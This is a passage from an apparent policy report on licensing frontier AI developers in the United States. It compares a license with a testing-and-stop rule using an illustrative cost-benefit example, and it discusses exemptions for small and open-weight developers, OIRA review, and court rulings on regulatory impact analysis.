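Thresholds can limit the burden on small developers. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes two financial tests for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations. The rules would apply to a developer whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million, and also to one whose yearly AI research and development budget exceeds $1 billion. If Congress used the same tests for a license, a $20 million application would cost a covered developer less than 4% of its yearly AI revenue or less than 2% of its yearly AI research and development spending.

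The licensing option described earlier exempts most startups, since it covers only developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. But a growing company might limit its revenue or AI spending to stay exempt. In France, where extra labor rules apply above a certain number of employees, unusually many firms stay just below that number.

The main problem with these exemptions is that a small company can build a dangerous model. Under Anthropic's tests, a company that earned $300 million and spent $600 million on research could release a leading model without a license. Anthropic concedes that dangerous models may need less computing power over time and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. If exempt developers accounted for another tenth of the total risk in the running example, the veto's value would fall from $15 billion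 to about $13.4 billion a year.

Lawsuits are also least likely to deter companies with few assets, as in Shavell's model. In Rogers's study, the safety improvements after the FDA relaxed its rules came mostly from larger firms. An AI startup exempt from the license could therefore have little to fear from lawsuits.

Break-even analysis can show when an exemption makes sense. Suppose a small developer's model would add $600 million a year in value. A 90-day delay would cost about $148 million, and the application would cost another $20 million, for a total of $168 million. Requiring a license would be worthwhile if it lowered the yearly chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe by at least one in 60,000. A reduction that large is plausible for a model with leading abilities in biology or hacking, and very unlikely for an ordinary chatbot. The agency could therefore exempt small developers unless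 a short screening test found dangerous abilities, and pay for the test itself.

Congress could also pay for small developers' applications. The cost to society would be the same, but taxpayers would bear it, so the cost of applying would no longer keep startups out. Ten such applications a year would cost $200 million. A startup could still run out of cash during a long wait.

### Developers that publish their weights

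Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, would face a higher barrier than developers of hosted models. Smith notes that people can modify such a model once it is public, so the applicant would have to show that it stays safe after others remove its safeguards. Officials could not rely on the usual conditions, such as monitoring users or limiting access, because the developer can do neither. Anthropic's proposed remedy of restricting access to models already in use would fail for the same reason.

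The agency would have to either allow a developer to publish a model's weights or refuse, perhaps while letting the developer offer the model on its own servers. If the model is dangerous, refusal serves the license's purpose. If it is not, hospitals and companies that need to keep their data in-house lose a model they could have run themselves, and researchers lose one they could have examined in detail. Developers that sell hosted access also face one less competitor, so they can charge more. Americans could still download foreign models, which would reduce both these losses and the safety benefit of refusing the American one. An analyst who adjusts one estimate for this should also adjust the other.

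Revenue tests work badly for developers that publish their models' weights. Suppose a company spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research, gives its models away and earns only $20 million. It would need no license under the option described earlier, which covers only developers that meet both the revenue test and the spending test, even though the case for a license is strongest for its releases. Anthropic's tests would cover the company because meeting either one is enough. An analyst could close the gap by dropping the revenue test for published weights under both options, so that they still cover the same models.

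### Why large developers support regulation

Critics suspect large developers want rules that keep competitors out. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that lobbying for a license "can be seen as regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. They add that a license would give the companies more power in later policy debates by letting them dismiss critics as outsiders who don't understand AI. Even Smith, who favors licensing, warns that overbroad restrictions could lock in the dominance of a handful of companies.

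The companies may also believe what they say about the danger. Anthropic wrote, in explaining a donation to the political group Public First Action, that governments need time to build the capacity to contain AI's risks and that transparency alone is no longer enough. Anthropic's thresholds fit this reading. An earlier proposal, for transparency rules only, had a revenue test of about $100 million, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. A company trying to burden startups would have had little reason to raise that figure to $500 million, although the June obligations are also heavier and might have lost support if they had covered more companies.

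Anthropic's position on state laws is harder to interpret. In June it said Congress should override state laws only with federal rules at least as strong as the toughest measures in its own framework. Its October draft bill would override some state laws but give the government only narrow powers to halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic may want one light national rule in place of several state ones, or it may have settled for what it thought Congress would pass.

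Better evidence of a company's motives would come from its position on terms that cost a large developer more than its rivals. A company seeking protection is likely to favor high fixed costs and an exemption for models already on sale, while one worried about catastrophe is likely to accept fees that rise with revenue, help for small applicants, and review of its own internal models. Records of private lobbying would be more informative than public statements, since a company can praise a bill publicly while asking legislators to weaken it. Continued support for strict rules after a company loses its lead would also suggest that its concern is sincere.

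A license can shut out startups whatever its supporters intended, so an analyst can estimate the cost without settling their motives. But she will depend on large developers for much of her information about application costs and risks. She should check their figures against those of smaller developers, who have the opposite interest in the result.

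## Comparing licensing with the next less stringent option

In the running example, a license could turn out better or worse than the testing-and-stop option, depending mainly on how quickly the agency decides.

### The example in one table

A license removes 75% of the expected yearly loss of $100 billion, and the testing-and-stop option removes 60%. Each month of delay to all 12 models costs $6 billion. Testing and reporting cost $1.5 billion a year under either option, and a license adds $0.5 billion for applications and a larger agency. The agency can decide 18 applications a year if reviews average two months, and 15 if they average four.

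| Billions of dollars a year | Testing-and-stop option | License, two-month review | License, four-month review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss prevented | 60 | 75 | 75 |
| Testing and reporting | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Extra administration | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Delay | 0 | 12 | 24 |
| Net benefit compared with no rule | 58.5 | 61 | 49 |
| Incremental net benefit over the testing-and-stop option | – | 2.5 | −9.5 |

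Either license is much better than no rule, but only the faster one is better than the testing-and-stop option. The slower license, with four-month reviews, would cost residents $24.5 billion a year more than testing-and-stop and provide $15 billion in extra safety benefits, leaving them $9.5 billion worse off.

The numbers in this table are all invented to illustrate how the comparison works, so they can't show whether the United States should license frontier AI. The faster license's $2.5 billion advantage is very small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. If that license removed 72% of the risk instead of 75%, it would fall $0.5 billion short of the milder option.

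### Break-even points

An analyst who doesn't trust the inputs can ask how far each one could move before the ranking changed. The license's extra $15 billion has to cover $0.5 billion of administration and the cost of delay, so the longest average review it can afford is:

365 × ($15 billion − $0.5 billion) / $72 billion = about 74 days

An agency that receives 12 applications a year must be able to decide about 17 a year to stay under that limit, according to the queue formula. CAISI's pace of about 16 evaluations a year would fall just short. The licensing option's 90-day target is also too long, because even if the agency always met it, residents would be $3.3 billion a year worse off than under the testing-and-stop option.

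The 74-day limit assumes that the milder option doesn't delay model releases, because developers run their own final tests during the 21 days of government access. If they couldn't, that option would cost another $4.1 billion a year. The limit for the license would rise to about 95 days, and a 90-day review would narrowly pass.

The agency won't know its average review time when it writes the rule. If that time will be either two months or four, the license beats the milder option on average only when the chance of two months is above 79%, because the loss at four months is almost four times the gain at two.

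More thorough reviews might remove more risk, but the testing-and-stop option leaves only 40% of the risk to remove. Even if licensing removed all of that, it would add no more than $40 billion a year in benefits, and it would cost more than that if reviews averaged more than about 200 days.

Whether licensing is better than the next less stringent option depends on the yearly chance of catastrophe as well as the speed of review. The two-month license breaks even at a chance of 0.83%, and the four-month license at 1.63%. At the running example's 1%, only the two-month license is better than the less stringent option. Neither license would be better at 0.5%, and both would be at 2%.

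The size of the loss matters too. The next table gives the reduction in risk that would cover each option's extra cost. The first column compares the testing-and-stop option with no rule, and the other two compare a license with the testing-and-stop option.

| Loss from one event | Testing-and-stop option | License, two-month review | License, four-month review |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 0.015 percentage points a year | 0.125 points | 0.245 points |
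| $1 trillion | 0.15 points | 1.25 points | 2.45 points |
| $1 billion | 1.5 fewer events a year | 12.5 fewer events | 24.5 fewer events |

If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, even the faster license would have to lower the catastrophe's yearly chance by a further 1.25 percentage points, which is impossible because that chance is only 1%. The milder option would need to lower it by just 0.15 points and would probably still be worthwhile.

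Preventing events near the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe can't justify a license either. The license would have to prevent 12.5 more of them a year than the milder option does, which is more than one for each model released. The argument for a license over the milder option therefore depends on disasters that cost at least $8.3 trillion, with the other inputs unchanged.

The first table also leaves out the cost of companies that never enter the market and models that developers abandon. With two-month reviews, these costs must stay within $2.5 billion a year for licensing to remain the better option. Losing four startups' models, each worth $600 million a year, would cost $2.4 billion.

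The cost of wrongly refusing models also has to come out of the same $2.5 billion. Keeping a harmless model off the market for a year costs $6 billion. The table already counts $1 billion of that as delay, so each mistake adds $5 billion, and one every two years would cancel the faster license's advantage. Some mistakes are almost certain, because the 75% figure assumes that officials refuse or restrict nearly every model they suspect. Officials would sometimes halt harmless models under the milder option too, but probably less often, since they would need evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

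Discounting doesn't affect the ranking if costs and benefits arrive in the same year. But if the harm from a model typically occurred ten years after release, the veto's $15 billion benefit would be worth $11.2 billion today at a 3% discount rate and $7.6 billion at 7%. The two-month license would then rank below the next less stringent option at both rates.

### Other ways to design the license

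The agency might do better by changing the license than by choosing between these two options. The table shows how three such changes would affect the extra safety benefit, the cost of delay and the final comparison, in billions of dollars a year.

| Design | Extra safety benefit, four-month review | Delay cost, four-month review | Advantage over testing-and-stop, two-month review | Advantage, four-month review |
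|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment license | 15 | 24 | 2.5 | −9.5 |
| Approval by default after two months | 5.9 | 9.4 | 1.4 | −4.0 |
| Staged release | 15 | 16 | 6.5 | −1.5 |
| License for the developer | Unknown | About 0 | Extra safety benefit minus 0.5 | Extra safety benefit minus 0.5 |

**Approval by default.** An application could succeed automatically if the agency hasn't decided within two months. In the queue model, an agency whose reviews would average four months misses that deadline for 61% of applications. To stop those models later, officials would need the same evidence as under the testing-and-stop option, so the veto keeps only 39% of its value. The cost of delay also falls, because no model waits more than two months. The deadline therefore limits the harm a slow agency can do, but it also removes some of the benefit of a fast one.

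The estimate assumes that dangerous models are no more likely than others to still be under review when the deadline passes. They would probably take longer to review, so the veto would lose more of its value than estimated. Automatic approval at the deadline turns the license into a notification requirement, like the one in American drug law before 1962.

Under a staged release, officials could let approved users have the model immediately while the review continued. If these users receive a third of the model's value, the cost of delay falls by a third, and the longest review worth its cost rises from 74 days to 110. A third may be too high, since GPT-5.6 went to only about 20 companies at first.

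Early use could also change the safety estimate. It might reveal dangers that tests missed, but it would give thieves and careless users an earlier chance to do harm. The analyst should ask whether officials could get the same benefit under the milder option, which already lets them restrict a model instead of halting it.

**Licensing the developer.** The agency could instead approve a company's security, testing methods and management, and renew that approval every few years. A licensed developer could then release models without waiting, so officials would lose their veto over each one. But licensing would need to remove only another 0.5% of the total risk to justify its $0.5 billion administrative cost, and better protection against theft might achieve that.

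The main drawback of licensing is that it would make it harder for new companies to enter the market, because they could not release any models until they had a license. Revoking a license would also take all of a developer's models off the market at once, so officials might hesitate to revoke the license of a company with millions of customers.

### Faults to look for

A supporter of licensing can make a slow license look good by comparing it only with no rule. The four-month license then appears to gain $49 billion a year, but the comparison leaves out a milder rule that would gain $58.5 billion.

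An agency that prefers the milder rule can instead design the license to do badly in the comparison. If it assumed that reviews would take a year, delay would cost $72 billion and the license would be $57.5 billion worse than the testing-and-stop option. It could get that result just by staffing the licensing office for only 13 decisions a year. A reviewer should ask whether people who favor licensing would accept the design as a fair version of their proposal.

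Some analyses include the cost of paperwork but omit the cost of delay. In the running example, omitting delay puts the license $14.5 billion a year ahead of the milder option, however slow the agency is. Using the statutory deadline as the expected wait is a subtler form of this mistake, because it omits any delay past the deadline.

An analyst can also easily assume, often without saying so, that a review catches every dangerous model. If she assumed perfect detection under the license but kept 90% under the milder option, the veto's value would rise from $15 billion to about $23 billion. If she assumed the license prevented the whole $100 billion loss, the four-month license would appear $15.5 billion better than the milder option instead of $9.5 billion worse.

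Agencies have made comparable mistakes with much simpler products. *Evaluating the Quality and Use of Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Ellig 2016) describes an Agriculture Department rule on inspecting catfish. The department's risk assessment had found only one salmonella outbreak in 20 years that might have come from catfish. But the department estimated the rule's benefits by assuming that salmonella was as common in catfish as in chicken, so it predicted that the rule would prevent more illnesses than anyone had ever linked to catfish.

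Another common fault is to dismiss an alternative without evidence. The Mercatus Center's *Regulatory Alternatives* gives the example of an agency writing a rule on cranes and derricks, which acknowledged that some states had approved safety plans but didn't consider whether any state already dealt with cranes. An analysis of AI licensing would have the same fault if it mentioned California's and New York's laws without estimating how much risk they remove.

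### How often agencies compare real alternatives

Ellig's paper reports a project at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University. Two trained evaluators read the analysis for each of the 130 economically significant rules that executive agencies proposed between 2008 and 2013 and that required or prohibited some activity. They scored each part from 0 to 5, using criteria drawn from Executive Order 12866 and the 2003 circular. In the table, a score of 4 or 5 means reasonably thorough and a score of 0 or 1 means seriously deficient.

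| Part of the analysis | Reasonably thorough | Seriously deficient |
|---|---|---|
| Naming alternatives | 70% | 11% |
| Covering a wide range of solutions or levels of stringency | 19% | 26% |
| Estimating the alternatives' benefits | 37% | 31% |
| Estimating their costs | 44% | 17% |
| Comparing their net benefits | 30% | 34% |

Agencies usually named some alternatives, but fewer than a third properly compared their net benefits. For 55% of the rules, the agency neither showed that it had chosen the option with the highest net benefits nor explained why it had chosen another. Only 12% of the analyses covered reasonably well the costs that arise when people change their behavior. For an AI license, these costs would include the models that developers abandon and the startups that never open.

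Hahn and Dudley (2007) found similar gaps in an older study, *How Well Does the U.S. Government Do Benefit-Cost Analysis?*, which examined 74 EPA analyses from 1982 to 1999. Fourteen considered no alternative, and only 27% of the 74 calculated net benefits for any alternative. The share that put a dollar figure on the alternatives' costs fell from 78% under President Reagan to 43% under President Clinton.

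Lack of data can't be the whole explanation. In 37 of the analyses, EPA considered an alternative and gave a dollar value for some of the proposed rule's benefits. In 13 of those, it gave no dollar value for the alternatives' benefits, though it could probably have used the same methods.

Hahn and Dudley recorded only whether an analysis included an alternative, not whether it was reasonable. A licensing option designed to fail would have counted as much as a serious one. The Mercatus evaluators judged quality but didn't check the underlying science. Both studies may therefore understate the problem.

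Agencies may still consider more options than they publish. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises agencies on procedure, says that in practice they almost always develop and consider alternatives, especially for complex and novel rules. Most of those alternatives come from people outside the agency. Supporters and opponents of AI licensing would do well to submit their own designs early, with estimates of how long review would take and how much risk it would remove, instead of waiting to criticize the agency's version.

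### What OIRA checks

The Department of Transportation's *RIA Checklist* lists the questions that OIRA asks about a regulatory impact analysis. They include whether the agency has assessed milder and stricter alternatives, as the circular advises, and whether it has assessed distinct parts of the rule separately.

The second question could change the result for AI. Suppose three of the 12 models in the running example have published weights, and they account for $9 billion of the $15 billion in losses that the veto prevents. With two-month reviews, delaying those three costs $3 billion, so licensing them gains $6 billion before administrative costs. Licensing the nine hosted models prevents $6 billion of losses but costs $9 billion in delay. Licensing all 12 still has a net benefit of $2.5 billion after administrative costs, but licensing only the models with published weights would have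 a net benefit of at least $5.5 billion.

The White House's *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a primer on the circular, says agencies should also consider who gains and loses, and effects they can't put in dollars. With a margin as small as $2.5 billion, the agency could reasonably base its choice on these effects. It should say which ones it relied on, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether it used them to justify a decision it had already made.

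OIRA can send a rule back to the agency, but it has few people to find faults in it. *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review?* (Graham and Noe, 2026) reports that OIRA has had between 40 and 60 staff since 1990. An office that small can easily notice that an agency has left out the milder option, but checking whether a license would remove 75% of the risk would take AI expertise that OIRA would probably have to borrow, perhaps from the licensing agency itself.

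The cost offsets required since 2025 could also override the comparison. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, argue that the offset requirement effectively replaces the benefit-cost test. Under OMB's method of valuing permanent costs, the two-month license would need about $200 billion in offsetting savings if OMB counted delay as a cost. That is nearly as much as the whole government claimed in fiscal year 2025. The testing-and-stop option would need about $21 billion. An agency might therefore choose the milder option even if its analysis favored the license.

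Fraas and colleagues point out that administrations have an interest in defending the rules they favor. They suggest Congress ask one of its own agencies, such as the Congressional Budget Office, to estimate the effects of major rules. Such an estimate would be especially useful for an AI license, because the licensing agency would be forecasting its own speed and skill.

### What courts check

Executive Order 12866 does not give anyone a right to sue over a poor analysis. Challengers instead rely on the statute that authorizes the rule, or on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions.

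In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that made it easier for shareholders to nominate company directors. Securities law required the commission to consider the rule's effects on efficiency, competition and capital formation. The court held that the commission had "inconsistently and opportunistically framed the costs and benefits of the rule", according to Justia's *Business Roundtable, et al. v. SEC* (2011). For example, the commission expected shareholders to use the rule often when estimating the benefits, but rarely when estimating the costs.

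An AI agency could easily do something similar. In the running example's main table, the estimate of losses a license prevents is based on frequent refusals, but the costs omit the value of the refused models. An agency that published such a table uncorrected would give challengers a good argument.

*Michigan v. EPA* (2015) concerned mercury and other pollutants from power plants. The Clean Air Act let EPA regulate them if it found this "appropriate and necessary", and EPA made that finding without considering cost. It later estimated the cost at $9.6 billion a year and the direct benefits it could measure at $4 million to $6 million, though it expected much larger benefits from reductions in other pollution. The Supreme Court held that EPA should have considered cost, because no regulation is "appropriate" if it does significantly more harm than good. The Court did not uphold the finding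 on the basis of EPA's later analysis, because the agency had said that the analysis played no part in its decision.

The Court let EPA decide how to account for cost and did not require a dollar value for every effect. This would help an agency that couldn't credibly estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. The agency would still have to explain why the safety benefit justified the delay.

Graham and Noe think courts now expect more than that. They argue that *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, makes benefit-cost analysis a practical necessity. Both men worked at OIRA and may be inclined to think its methods are spreading, but court rulings offer some support for their view. In 2026 a federal court in Texas threw out a Federal Trade Commission rule on merger notifications, partly because the commission had not considered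 less burdensome alternatives. According to ACUS, a court sent back limits on Atlantic shark fishing for the same reason in 1998. A court reviewing an AI licensing requirement would very likely ask why testing and a power to halt models were not enough.

Better analysis seems to make courts less likely to overturn a rule, but only when the agency explains how it used the analysis. Carrigan, Ellig and Xie (2024), in *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk*, followed 126 of the rules that the Mercatus evaluators had scored, and found that courts had overturned at least part of 23. When the agency had explained how it used its analysis, each extra point on the 20-point quality scale was associated with a 3.7-percentage-point lower chance that a court would overturn part of the rule. Quality made no measurable difference when the agency had not given that explanation.

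Explaining how the agency used the analysis increased the risk of a court overturning the rule only when the analysis was very poor, scoring five points or less. The explanation probably leads judges to examine the analysis more closely. But 23 overturned rules are few for a statistical model with more than 20 control variables. Carrigan and colleagues also counted every rule that a court overturned, whether or not the economic analysis was the reason.

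An agency can also lose in court for regulating too little. Carrigan and colleagues cite a review of major appeals-court decisions on agencies' economic analysis. Judges rejected 57% of the challenges. When they struck down part of an agency's decision, 56% of the rulings suggested that the agency had not regulated enough. An agency that chose the testing-and-stop option after comparing it with a licensing option designed to fail could face such a challenge.
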